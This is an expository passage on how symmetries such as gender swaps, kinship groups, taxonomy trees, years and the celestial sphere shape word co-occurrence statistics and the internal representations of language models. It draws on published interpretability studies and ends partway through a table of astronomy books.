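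### Unequal defaults and interacting attributes

Ishibashi and colleagues partly blame pairs like actor and actress. "Actress" is always feminine, but "actor" often covers both sexes. Linguists call the general member of such a pair unmarked and the restricted one marked. Opposites show the same pattern. "How old is she?" can be asked about a baby, while "How young is she?" suggests that she is young.

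Korchinski and colleagues include one kind of inequality in their model, a difference in frequency between an attribute's two values. Suppose words with the marked value make up a third of the text. With s = 0.4, the attribute's factor is then 1.4 for two marked words, 1.1 for two unmarked words and 0.8 for a mixed pair. Swapping the two values would exchange 1.4 with 1.1, so the swap isn't a symmetry. Gender in this model divides the whole vocabulary, and R must average 1 over everything that appears near a word, so the rarer value has stronger associations with itself, as the rarer keys do in music. Differences in frequency had no such effect on the months because they are a tiny part of the vocabulary.

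This kind of asymmetry is mild, because subtracting the row and column averages removes it. The logarithms of the three factors change from 0.34, 0.10 and −0.22 to 0.22, 0.22 and −0.22. But the model gives every pair the same imbalance, whereas "actor" is neutral far more often than "king". Such differences between pairs break both the swap and the constant offset.

Attributes that interact disrupt the parallelogram more, because it depends on the attributes being independent. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies nested distinctions such as bird or fish, which apply only to animals. Swapping bird for fish therefore has no meaning for a tree. A word's extra senses can also interact with an attribute. For example, "queen" is also the name of a bee and a rock band, and "king" has no matching senses.

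Words with no value for an attribute are less of a problem. When Korchinski and colleagues added a neutral value to their model, the contrast between the two original values kept nearly the same eigenvalue, and a new direction separated neutral words from the rest. The swap still exchanges the two original values and leaves neutral words unchanged.

### How well analogies work

Analogy scores can exaggerate how regular the offsets are. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) describe two objections in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. Linzen found in 2016 that the predicted point is often closest to one of the three words in the question, so the expected answer is chosen only because the test excludes those words. Rogers and colleagues found in 2017 that the usual answers tend to be predictable from how similar the three words are, without using the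 relation between them. People's answers also follow the parallelogram imperfectly. In a large set of human completions from 2020, simple similarity rules accounted for the full range of answers better than parallelograms did.

Liu and colleagues asked whether the parallelogram was a bad theory or people were bad at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had people rate how well the answers preserved the relation. Five of the six models scored higher than people, though by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models' answers also fitted parallelograms better in GloVe, a separate set of word vectors. When the comparison included only the most common answers, the models' advantage disappeared, but closeness to a parallelogram still predicted the ratings. This supports offsets as a rough description of good analogies, but it doesn't test swaps,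 since every question runs in one direction.

Offsets inside a language model are clearer when unrelated information is removed. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, studied Llama-2-7b, where some attention heads (components that move information between words) copy meanings and others copy spellings. They used the weights of the meaning-copying heads to extract the semantic part of each activation. This raised accuracy from 47% to 80% on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, with the possible answers limited to words in the task. The spelling-copying heads worked better for grammatical pairs such as code and coding, so those offsets may reflect the words' form more than their meaning.

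Offsets were not expected to work for opposites. If the same offset took every word to its opposite, possible − impossible would equal impossible − possible, which would put both words at the same point. This argument is stronger for pairs like hot and cold than for pairs like possible and impossible, which have a consistent direction from the plain word to the one with a negative prefix.

### Marriage classes

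In some societies, the rules of marriage and descent define a mathematical group exactly. The mathematician André Weil worked out the algebra in 1949 for the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. His analysis is an appendix to Lévi-Strauss (1982), *As estruturas elementares do parentesco*, a Portuguese edition of *The Elementary Structures of Kinship*.

Weil considered societies divided into classes, where a person's sex and their parents' type of marriage determine the one type of marriage they can enter. Let f(M) be the type open to a son of a marriage of type M, and g(M) the type open to a daughter. Both functions must rearrange the types without losing any, since otherwise some types would die out. They therefore generate a group.

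The Kariera of Western Australia, whom Brown described in *Three Tribes of Western Australia*, had four classes. Call them A, B, C and D. A marries B, and C marries D, with the children's class as follows:

| Type of marriage | Children's class | Son's marriage, f | Daughter's marriage, g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M₁: A man, B woman | D | M₄ | M₃ |
| M₂: B man, A woman | C | M₃ | M₄ |
| M₃: C man, D woman | B | M₂ | M₁ |
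| M₄: D man, C woman | A | M₁ | M₂ |

For example, a daughter of an M₁ marriage belongs to class D, so she marries a man of class C, and their marriage is of type M₃. Applying f twice or g twice gives back the starting type. Applying f and g in either order takes M₁ to M₂. The group generated by f and g has four elements, acts freely and transitively on the marriage types, and has the same structure as the group of gender and royalty swaps.

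The algebra also determines which cousins can marry. If a brother and sister's parents had a marriage of type M, the brother's daughter marries in type g(f(M)) and the sister's son in type f(g(M)), so a man can marry his mother's brother's daughter when fg = gf. Similarly, he can marry his father's sister's daughter when f² = g². The Kariera rules satisfy both conditions.

In another of Weil's examples, four classes form a ring. Men of A marry women of B, men of B marry women of C, and so on, and children belong to the class after their mother's. g moves each marriage type one place around the ring and f moves it two, so the group is Z₄, the same as for the seasons. A man can marry his mother's brother's daughter but not his father's sister's daughter, because f² returns each type to its starting place while g² moves it halfway round the ring.

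The order in which kinship relations combine can also matter. *A non-commutative marriage system in the South Pacific* applies Weil's method to the marriage system of Ambrym, an island in Vanuatu, and finds the six-element group of symmetries of a triangle. For example, a man's son-in-law's son belongs to a different class from his son's son-in-law.

Kinship rules can have an exact symmetry without people following them exactly. Weil analysed a version of the rules of the Murngin of northern Australia with eight classes and two alternating marriage formulas. He found that a society following these rules would split into two populations that never intermarry. Lévi-Strauss argued that ethnographers would have noticed such a split, so the Murngin can't have applied the rules exactly as stated.

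### English kin terms

English kin terms can be swapped in two ways, though they don't assign people to marriage classes. One swap exchanges the sexes, switching mother with father, aunt with uncle and niece with nephew. This works neatly because, as *Representing Anthropological Knowledge* explains, English kin terms don't specify the sex of the connecting relative, so an uncle can be either parent's brother. The other swap reverses the generations and keeps the sex, switching mother with daughter, father with son and aunt with niece. The two swaps generate a four-element group on mother, father, daughter and son, with the same structure as the Kariera group. Only the swap of sexes changes "brother" and "sister", and neither swap changes "cousin".

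These swaps act on the words, but the family relations themselves don't form a group in English. A Kariera man belongs to the same class as his father's father, whereas in English, repeating "father of" leads to a grandfather, then a great-grandfather, and never back to the start. nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes an approach by Lawvere and Schanuel that treats "mother of" and "father of" as functions without inverses. This suits English because siblings have the same mother, so "mother of" can't be reversed to pick out one child. *Semantic Query Language for Temporal Genealogical Trees* (2018) similarly models American kin terms as paths through a family tree.

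The swaps could still be statistical symmetries. For mother, father, daughter and son, they would reduce the ten independent entries of M* to four. Mother–father would need the same association as daughter–son, mother–daughter the same as father–son, and mother–son the same as father–daughter. Swapping the sexes seems more likely to work than swapping the generations, because text often mentions parents as a couple, and a couple may not have both a son and a daughter. Counting these pairs in Wikipedia would test both swaps. Swapping the sexes could fail there if biographies that name only a person's father make father–son stronger than mother–daughter.

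## Taxonomies

A taxonomy places each word under a more general one, so "owl" comes under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". A symmetry of this hierarchy is a rearrangement of the words that preserves the relation "is a kind of". Such a rearrangement cannot move a word up or down, but it can swap words at the same level, and a regular tree allows a great many such rearrangements.

### Swapping branches

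A small taxonomy might put owl and robin under "bird", and trout and salmon under "fish". The tree keeps its structure if we swap owl with robin, trout with salmon, or the whole bird branch with the whole fish branch. We can make or skip each of these three swaps, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 symmetries.

The order of the swaps matters. If we swap owl with robin and then exchange the branches, owl ends up in salmon's old place. If we exchange the branches first, owl moves to trout's place, so swapping the two places under "bird" no longer moves it.

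Joining two copies of a smaller tree under a new top node makes a larger tree. Each symmetry of the larger tree combines any symmetry of the left copy, any symmetry of the right copy, and a choice of whether to swap the copies. If the smaller tree has N symmetries, the larger one therefore has 2N². Trees with 2, 4, 8 and 16 words at the bottom have 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 symmetries. Mathematicians call this construction a wreath product, and repeating it at every level gives an iterated wreath product. *Symmetry in Data Mining and Analysis* (2008) uses it to describe the tree diagrams that statisticians draw when they group data into clusters, because flipping any branch leaves the clusters unchanged.

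The group can take any bottom word to any other, so its action on those words is transitive. The action isn't free, because swapping trout with salmon leaves owl in place. The theorem for free and transitive actions therefore doesn't apply, but M* still commutes with every symmetry. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) proves that a symmetry can take one pair of bottom words to another exactly when the pairs' closest shared ancestors are at the same level. For eight bottom words, M* therefore has four independent entries instead of 36.

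### Contrasts at several scales

Engineers came to this group through image processing. Foote, Mirchandani and colleagues (2000), in *A wreath product group approach to signal and image processing*, proposed using wreath products to break signals into parts, as ordinary Fourier analysis uses shifts. For a binary tree, the parts turn out to be Haar wavelets, as Foote, Mirchandani and Rockmore (2004) explain in *Two-dimensional wreath product group-based image processing*. A Haar wavelet is positive on one branch below a node, negative on the other and zero everywhere else. With eight bottom words, there are four kinds of pattern:

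- one constant pattern;
- one that contrasts the two halves of the tree;
- two that each contrast the two pairs within a half;
- four that each contrast the two words in a pair.

The contrasts of each kind span an irreducible representation of the tree's group, so they play the same role for a tree as harmonics do for a cycle. As Thornton explains in *Unification of Signal Transform Theory* (2026), they are eigenvectors of every table that swapping branches leaves unchanged.

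The eigenvalues follow from a short sum. Let c₀ be a word's entry with itself, c₁ its association with the other word in its pair, c₂ its association with the words in the neighbouring pair, and c₃ its association with the words in the other half of the tree. The eigenvalues are then

- within a pair: c₀ − c₁
- between pairs: c₀ + c₁ − 2c₂
- between halves: c₀ + c₁ + 2c₂ − 4c₃.

The second eigenvalue exceeds the first by 2(c₁ − c₂), and the third exceeds the second by 4(c₂ − c₃). So if association weakens as the shared ancestor becomes more remote, broader contrasts have larger eigenvalues. A word2vec-like model, which learns patterns in descending order of eigenvalue, would then separate the main branches of the taxonomy before the smaller ones.

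### A tree and a ring with the same group

Suppose the association is 1 for each word with itself, 0.4 within a pair and 0.1 across pairs.

| M* | owl | robin | trout | salmon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| owl | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| robin | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| trout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| salmon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The constant pattern has eigenvalue 1.6, and the contrast between birds and fish, (1, 1, −1, −1), has eigenvalue 1.2. The patterns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separate the words within each pair, both have eigenvalue 0.6.

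The eight symmetries of this table are also the rotations and reflections of a ring of four. If owl and robin are at opposite corners of a square, and trout and salmon are at the other two, every symmetry of the square keeps each pair together because it takes opposite corners to opposite corners. The square also has eight symmetries, so the two groups are the same. The tree therefore has the same possible patterns as the ring of seasons, where winter is opposite summer and spring is opposite autumn.

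| Pattern | Eigenvalue in the tree | Eigenvalue in the ring of seasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four words alike | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| One pair against the other | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Differences within the pairs (two patterns) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The order differs because words in the tree are most strongly associated with the other word in their pair, whereas seasons are most strongly associated with their neighbours on the ring, which belong to the other pair. After the constant pattern, the coarse split comes next in the tree, and the plane containing the circle comes next in the ring. In general, if the association is a within pairs and b across them, the split has eigenvalue 1 + a − 2b and the plane has eigenvalue 1 − a, so the split comes before the plane exactly when a is greater than b.

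In both cases the four words are the corners of a tetrahedron, which would be regular if a and b were equal. The tree stretches it along the axis that separates the pairs, while the ring flattens it into a saddle. The group determines the possible components and the kernel determines their ranking, so we can't tell from a table's eight symmetries alone whether its words form a taxonomy or a cycle.

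### Words at every level

A real taxonomy also has words for the branches. In Nava and Wyart's example, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". No symmetry can move "animal" to "bird", so these seven words form three orbits, one for each level.

Nava and Wyart assume that M* depends only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet. Bird and fish are two steps apart, through "animal", and bird and flower are four. This assumption is stronger than symmetry under swaps. In a complete binary tree of fifteen words, M* has 120 independent entries. Symmetry under swaps reduces these to 20, and the distance rule to seven. For example, the distance rule requires bird–fish and bird–organism to have the same association because both pairs are two steps apart, although no swap takes one pair to the other.

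Suppose a pattern is positive on one branch below a node, equally negative on the other, and zero elsewhere. A word outside the two branches is as far from each word on one branch as from its counterpart on the other, so their contributions cancel when we multiply the pattern by M*. The result still has opposite signs on the two branches. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each one either takes one value per level or contrasts the two branches below a single node.

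The kernel, not symmetry, determines how strongly a contrast affects each level, such as whether it separates "plant" from "animal" further than "flower" from "bird". We would expect this when there are several orbits. Nava and Wyart prove that if association is positive and falls with every step, the leading eigenvector gives every word the same sign. Under the same conditions, the leading contrast between tall branches has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast between shorter branches.

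In Wikipedia, they found that average association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps d. Their fitted kernel is

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d),

so each extra step reduces the association by about 71%. For the seven organism words, this kernel gives an eigenvalue of 3.47 for the pattern with a single sign, 2.71 for plants against animals, and 1.80 for both flower against tree and bird against fish. The next eigenvalue, 1.73, belongs to a pattern that separates the levels. It is so close to 1.80 that small irregularities in the counts could easily mix this pattern with the finer splits.

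### Fifteen-word trees from WordNet

To test the prediction more widely, Nava and Wyart began with 11,735 nouns, each matched to a single WordNet entry. When WordNet listed several more general terms for a word, they kept only one. They also bridged the gaps left by missing words. They then sampled perfect binary trees of depth 3, which have one word at the top, then two, four and eight. Only 21 top words, including "organism" and "cognition", had enough suitable words below them. Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees for each.

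Comparing eigenvectors one by one would be unreliable, because patterns with equal or nearly equal eigenvalues mix. They instead compared the spaces that the k leading eigenvectors span. If the columns of V hold the predicted eigenvectors and those of U the measured ones, the alignment is

g(k) = (1/k) · (sum of the squared entries of UᵀV).

The value g(k) equals 1 when the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 when one is random. The overall score is the sum of g(k) − k/15 for k from 1 to 15, which is 7 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random spaces.

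One baseline shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary. A stricter one kept each tree's fifteen vectors but shuffled their positions within the tree. The stricter baseline matters because a nearly constant pattern changes little under any shuffle, so even a scrambled tree partly matches it.

Embeddings computed from the Wikipedia counts scored well above both baselines. So did the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model whose last layer uses them to score each possible next word. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the alignment was much weaker but still above the baselines. With trees of depth 2, which have only seven words each, 144 top words qualified, and most beat the stricter baseline. The results also held when Nava and Wyart replaced the exponential kernel with one that falls as a power of distance.

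This is good evidence that a word's place in the taxonomy affects its statistics in the predicted way. It is weaker evidence of how symmetric the statistics are. Nava and Wyart plot the average association at each distance, with error bars for the uncertainty of that average. Such a curve can be smooth even if individual pairs at the same distance differ greatly. For the months, averaging by interval reproduced 87% of the variation in M*, but Nava and Wyart give no such figure for taxonomies. We could get one by averaging each fifteen-word table over its 128 symmetries and calculating R².

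### Directions for "animal" and "bird"

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) had already found hierarchical structure in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. The paper derived this structure from what a concept's vector should do when we add it to the model's activation.

Gemma scores each possible next word y by the inner product of its final activation with the word's unembedding vector g(y). Adding a vector v to the activation changes the difference between the scores of two words by

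v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

If a vector v represents "animal", adding it should make animal words more likely without favouring fish over birds. Every animal word must then have the same inner product with v, so v is perpendicular to the difference between any fish word and any bird word. Park and colleagues prove that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part specific to birds. They expect trained models to satisfy this only approximately.

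They estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. When they added the vector for a contrast between two broad categories, the scores changed as intended on average:

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Change in a contrast below it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plant → animal | 5.13 | mammal → reptile: −0.06 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 | crystal → food: 0.38 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 | athlete → player: −0.15 |

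Although the changes in the lower contrasts averaged near zero, they varied across individual pairs of words, with standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5, which is substantial compared with the 5.13 for plants and animals. The test also uses only the formula above, so it measures the geometry of the vectors again and doesn't show how the rest of the model handles animals.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that much of this geometry would appear anyway. Park and colleagues first "whiten" the unembedding vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. In a high-dimensional space, this makes most word vectors nearly perpendicular to one another. Golechha and colleagues also found right angles for categories of random objects and in a model with random, untrained vectors. The vectors for "joy" and "sadness"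 were perpendicular too, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

Suppose all words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each category is represented by the average of its words' vectors. If a category of n words contains a smaller category, the inner product of the two averages is 1/n, which is also the squared length of the larger category's average. The difference between the averages is therefore perpendicular to the larger category's average, whatever the words mean.

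Park and colleagues controlled for this by estimating each category from its own random 70% of the words, so the sample for "bird" was no longer contained in the sample for "animal". The right angles remained with the real vectors, as they should if animal words outside the sample share a component with those inside it, but disappeared with shuffled vectors, where the cosines fell to around −0.2. The objection therefore weakens the plots of individual categories more than it weakens this result.

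Nava and Wyart offer a different explanation for the right angles that remain. They built artificial embeddings from the fitted kernel alone, with no language model, and applied the method of Park and colleagues to them. The specific part of each category was again nearly perpendicular to its parent, but not exactly so even without noise. The geometry therefore doesn't require a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. A model may still use this geometry, since the kernel explains where the vectors come from, while Park and colleagues' argument is about the effect of adding them.

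Neither account shows a model computing with swaps, since adding the plant-to-animal vector is a translation. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies a linear map from a specific concept in an earlier layer, such as Babe Ruth, to its category in a later layer, such as "baseball player". To work for many players, the map must send them all to about the same place, so it isn't a group operation.

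### Uneven branches

The derivation also works when nodes have more than two children, provided that all nodes at the same level have the same number. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that it fails for an irregular tree, because the branches being contrasted may differ in size or shape. Few branches of a real taxonomy match in both, and Nava and Wyart regard real WordNet trees as disturbed versions of regular ones.

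Their experiment reduces this problem by sampling regular trees, which keep exactly two words below every node even where the full taxonomy has dozens. Averaging over thousands of samples reduces the effect of individual words' peculiarities. Sánchez García found that the symmetries of WordNet as a whole only rearrange small clusters of points.

The main branches of a taxonomy can separate first even when no symmetry exchanges them. Suppose one branch has three words and the other has two, again with associations of 0.4 within a branch and 0.1 across. No rearrangement can exchange the branches because they differ in size. The two largest eigenvalues are 1.92 and 1.28, and the remaining three are 0.6. The eigenvector for 1.28 gives 0.25 to each word on the larger branch and −0.64 to each word on the smaller one, so it still separates the branches before any words within them, but the two values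 are no longer equal and opposite. Early separation of the main branches is therefore evidence that related words appear together, which doesn't require the branches to be interchangeable.

Even branches of a taxonomy with the same size and shape can differ in what people write about them. Swapping flower with bird and tree with fish exchanges plants with animals, but it is a symmetry of the text only if flower and fish are as strongly associated as bird and tree. Birds nest in trees, and writers have much less reason to mention fish with flowers. The swap preserves "is a kind of" but not "nests in", and both relations affect which words appear together in a corpus.

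## Years, places and stars

Historical years follow one another as evenly as months do, but 2020 doesn't lead back to 1700. If we shift the years from 1700 to 2020 forward by ten, the last ten land on 2021 to 2030, outside the set, and no year lands on 1700 to 1709. The shifts therefore don't form a group that acts on these 321 words.

Writers could still connect 1750 with 1760 exactly as often as 1850 with 1860. This partial symmetry would hold for every pair of years that stays inside the set after the shift. If M* depended only on the interval between two years, its 51,681 independent entries would reduce to 321. The only true symmetry, apart from the identity, would be the reflection that swaps 1700 with 2020, 1701 with 2019 and so on. That reflection alone would reduce the entries only to 25,921, so most of the regularity would come from the partial symmetry, which isn't a group action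 on the words.

### Waves on a line with ends

Karkada and colleagues found a way to derive the shape without a group, provided that association falls exponentially with the interval. Let x run from −1 for 1700 to 1 for 2020, and treat the years as a continuous line. A pattern φ is an eigenvector if

∫ e^(−|x−y|/σ) φ(y) dy = λφ(x),

where the integral runs over the whole line and σ is the interval over which association falls to 37%. The exponential has a sharp corner at x = y, so differentiating twice recovers φ from under the integral. The result is

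φ″ = −k²φ, with λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²).

The solutions are sine and cosine waves, and the formula for λ is the same as for the calendar. The ends make the difference. Around a ring, a wave has to meet itself when it returns to its starting point, so it must complete a whole number of cycles. On the line, every other year lies to the left of 2020, which forces the wave to satisfy φ′(1) = −φ(1)/σ there. For a sine wave this means

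tan k = −σk,

and the solutions are not whole numbers of cycles. The cosine waves have a similar condition once analysts subtract the average vector. Each wave is either a sine or a cosine about 1860 because of the reflection, the one true symmetry.

For example, suppose association falls to 37% over 40 years, so σ = 0.25. The table compares the first four waves on the line with those on a ring of 320 years.

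| Wave | Cycles on the line | Relative eigenvalue | Cycles on the ring | Relative eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.47 |

The ring's rotational symmetry makes its waves tie in pairs, and these ties disappear on the line. The ring also produces waves with any kernel, while this derivation for the line requires the exponential kernel.

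Plotting the first two waves against each other gives a horseshoe whose ends curl inward. It could easily be mistaken for a circle with a gap, so the ring that Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2 for the years of the twentieth century may be a horseshoe of this kind.

### The world wars in the curve

Karkada and colleagues compared this prediction with embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020, calculated from their large Wikipedia corpus. As predicted, association between years fell roughly exponentially. Years far apart had negative entries in M*, so the researchers added a constant to the table before fitting the curve. The constant doesn't affect the shape, because subtracting the average vector removes it.

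When Karkada and colleagues plotted pairs of principal components, the years followed the predicted curves. The frequencies and relative sizes of the waves matched the theory, but their absolute sizes generally did not, which they attribute to the negative eigenvalues of M*. The overall shape was much the same whichever start and end years they chose.

The curves had small kinks at the years of the two world wars. Wikipedia has many articles about those wars, and an article about the Second World War is likely to mention several of the years from 1939 to 1945. The war years would therefore appear together more often than equally spaced years in a quieter decade. The kinks are local and barely change the long waves.

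Gemma 2 2B processes each digit of a year separately, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar. The representations of the years still formed an open curve.

An experiment with historical events gives some support for the same shape. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences that dated people's births by an event, such as the day Pius X became pope, and asked who was oldest. Of seven candidate shapes, a semicircle fitted the activations best in all five instruction-tuned models. Distances across a semicircle depend only on the interval between two dates, as the partial symmetry requires. However, a version with unevenly spaced years came second in the three models they examined most closely.

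Models don't treat equal intervals between years alike when asked directly. *The Other Mind* (2025) had twelve models judge how similar pairs of years were. The larger models tended to rate two years as more similar the further both were from about 2025, so 1710 and 1720 would seem closer than 2010 and 2020. These judgments may depend on both how a model represents years and how it answers such questions, so they don't contradict the Wikipedia counts.

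### Reading a date with a straight ruler

The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date. A linear probe predicts a number by taking a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, with fixed weights. The coordinates rise and fall as the date increases steadily from 1700 to 2020, so the probe has to add weighted waves to produce a straight line, as a Fourier series does.

For a closed ring cut at one point, the series is

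x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The wave with n cycles accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variation in x, which is 61% for the first wave and 15% for the second. An embedding that includes the first R waves leaves less than 6/(π²R) of the variation unexplained. Karkada and colleagues prove a version of this bound for closed grids with any number of dimensions, assuming that slower waves have larger eigenvalues.

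Fitting the probe is easier on an open line because there is no jump at the cut to reproduce. With σ = 0.25, the first wave alone accounts for 85% of the variation in the date, and adding the third raises this to 96%. The second and fourth waves don't help because they have the same value for years equally far before and after 1860.

To test the bound, Karkada and colleagues repeatedly trained probes on 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. The error on the remaining years peaked at 60 components, because the probe could then fit its training years exactly. A standard penalty on large weights removed the peak.

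Accurate decoding is weaker evidence for this account when the words are names instead of years. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama 2. *World Properties without World Models* repeated the analysis on the same names and examined where the accuracy came from.

| Representation | R² for coordinates | R² for year of death |
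| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Average of the true country or century | 0.96–0.97 | 1.00 |

A predictor that uses only a person's century, or a place's country, can outperform Llama. Within a century, Llama's predicted death years correlated only 0.12 with the real ones. Within a country, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. A probe could achieve a high R² by sorting names into groups, even if association didn't fall smoothly with distance inside each group.

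The probes also failed to predict the coordinates of places on a continent missing from their training data. All of them did worse than guessing the continent's average position every time. This failure matters less than it seems to, because an embedding made of waves is curved, and a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can be very inaccurate on another.

### The map of the United States

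A map adds a second dimension and, usually, uneven spacing. If we slide the United States west until Ohio's centre reaches Indiana's, most of the other states' centres won't land on another state's centre. Even the partial symmetry of the years has little effect here. The table for the 48 contiguous states has 1,176 independent entries, but hardly any two pairs of states are exactly the same distance apart, so a rule that association depends only on distance forces almost no entries to be equal. The rule becomes informative only if we also assume that association changes smoothly with distance.

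Karkada and colleagues made that assumption by setting the entry for each pair of states to

10 · e^(−d/20),

where d is roughly the distance between their centres in degrees of latitude. No formula gives the eigenvectors of such an irregular table, so they calculated them numerically. They chose the values 10 and 20 by eye, but report that other choices gave similar patterns.

The remaining prediction is that the leading patterns vary slowly across the map, though not as exact waves. Nearby states should get similar values, and patterns with more rises and falls should come later. Karkada and colleagues found good qualitative agreement with this in word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they first had to discard the leading pattern, which separated states with two-part names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others. The full tables of similarities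 also contained other information about the states, although geography dominated.

They also calculated the embedding for a regular square grid with open edges. The middle of the grid kept its shape, but the edges were distorted, much as the ends of the line of years curl inwards.

The whole Earth has no edges, and its group of rotations can take any point to any other. Several results suggest that models represent it as round. In *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori trained linear probes to predict landmarks' positions in three dimensions instead of only their latitude and longitude. Tiblias and colleagues compared four shapes for world cities in three models with two to three billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale where higher is better, a sphere scored 2.14 to 2.29 and a flat map scored 1.77 to 1.95.

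However, rotations act on points on the globe, and they don't generally take cities to other cities. A rotation that moved Paris to New York would put many other cities in the sea. People also write about places in terms of borders and languages, which rotations don't preserve either. The night sky is a better candidate because constellations cover all of it, so every rotated point still lies in one.

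### A sphere of 188 names

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a representation of the night sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used the names of 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Pleiades. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near that object in the sky. None of the sentences mentioned coordinates.

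At each layer they reduced the activations to a few principal components, usually eight, and fitted a linear map from these to the object's position on a sphere. They fitted the map with one object left out, predicted its position, and repeated this for all 188 objects. In six of the seven models the predictions were clearly informative, with best R² values between 0.65 and 0.85 and median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would typically be off by 90 degrees, and a constellation typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

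A flat star chart might have produced similar results, because one of its two coordinates is almost the same as one of the sphere's three. The chart's other coordinate is right ascension, the sky's version of longitude, which jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. On a flat chart, neighbouring stars on opposite sides of the jump would be far apart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the squared distances between activations as a sum of contributions from each coordinate. The contribution of right ascension was zero or negative, which rules out a flat chart in those eight components. They also found no consistent sign of how far away each star is.

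The sphere was prominent only when the sentence was about the night sky. When the sentence was about an object's age, temperature or discovery, the leading eight components contained almost no information about the object's position. The model therefore doesn't arrange these names the same way in every context.

### From the sphere to its harmonics

Storan and colleagues explain the sphere with the version of their theorem for transitive actions that aren't free. Rotating the sky about the axis through Sirius leaves Sirius in place, so each point has a whole circle of rotations as its stabiliser. If M* depends only on the angle between two objects, its eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, which come in groups:

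- degree 1 has three patterns, which are the coordinates x, y and z;
- degree 2 has five, such as xy and 3z² − 1;
- degree 3 has seven.

All the patterns of one degree share an eigenvalue, as the sine and cosine do for the months. For degree ℓ it is

c = ½ ∫ C(t) P(t) dt,

where t is the cosine of the angle and runs from −1 to 1, C is the kernel, and P is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ. The first two of these polynomials are t and (3t² − 1)/2.

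Plotting only the degree-1 patterns gives the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found. The theory also predicts patterns of higher degree, which bend the sphere into more dimensions. In degree 2, opposite points of the sky have the same coordinates, just as January and July coincide on the second circle of months.

The theorem describes the whole sphere, but the 188 named objects are only a sample of points on it. A rotation that moved Sirius to Vega's position would move most of the other stars to points with no named object. The harmonics are exact only if the objects cover the sphere evenly, so Storan and colleagues gave more weight to objects in sparse regions.

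They reanalysed the published activations, using the layer of each model from which positions were easiest to decode. In Mistral Large 2, they sorted the pairs of objects by angle into ten-degree bins and replaced each pair's similarity with its bin's average. The averages reproduced 49% of the variation (R² = 0.49), compared with 0.2% after shuffling the objects. The figure for Bach's chords was 82%, but that calculation included each chord's similarity with itself, and this one excluded self-similarities. Angle is therefore a major influence on the similarities in Mistral, but about half of the variation has other sources. One is whether the object is a star or a constellation, which accounts for most of the first component.

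The harmonics appeared in roughly the predicted order. The first four components were mostly degree 1, the next four mostly degree 2, and degree 3 followed. The theory predicts groups of three and five, and Storan and colleagues attribute the extra degree-1 component to the distinction between stars and constellations. After they selected the best-matching dimensions and rotated them to fit the predictions, the average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2. The same procedure gave 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects.

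Five of the seven models had this ordering, with R² values between 0.40 and 0.58. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline at 0.24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had little harmonic structure at 0.07.

### Choosing the observing guides

To connect these activations with word counts, Storan and colleagues looked for text in which stars close together in the sky are also mentioned together. They measured this by correlating M* with the cosine of the angle between two objects.

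The Wikipedia sample text8 gave good results for the months. For the stars, the correlation in text8 was 0.01, because other meanings of their names dominate, such as the bird for Peacock and the programming language for Algol.

They then tried 24 old astronomy books and kept those whose correlation was significant at the 5% level. Four passed:

| Book | Correlation with sky position |
| --- | --- |
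| *Round the Year with the Stars* (1912) | 0.45 |
| *A Field Book of the Stars* (1907) | 0.34 |
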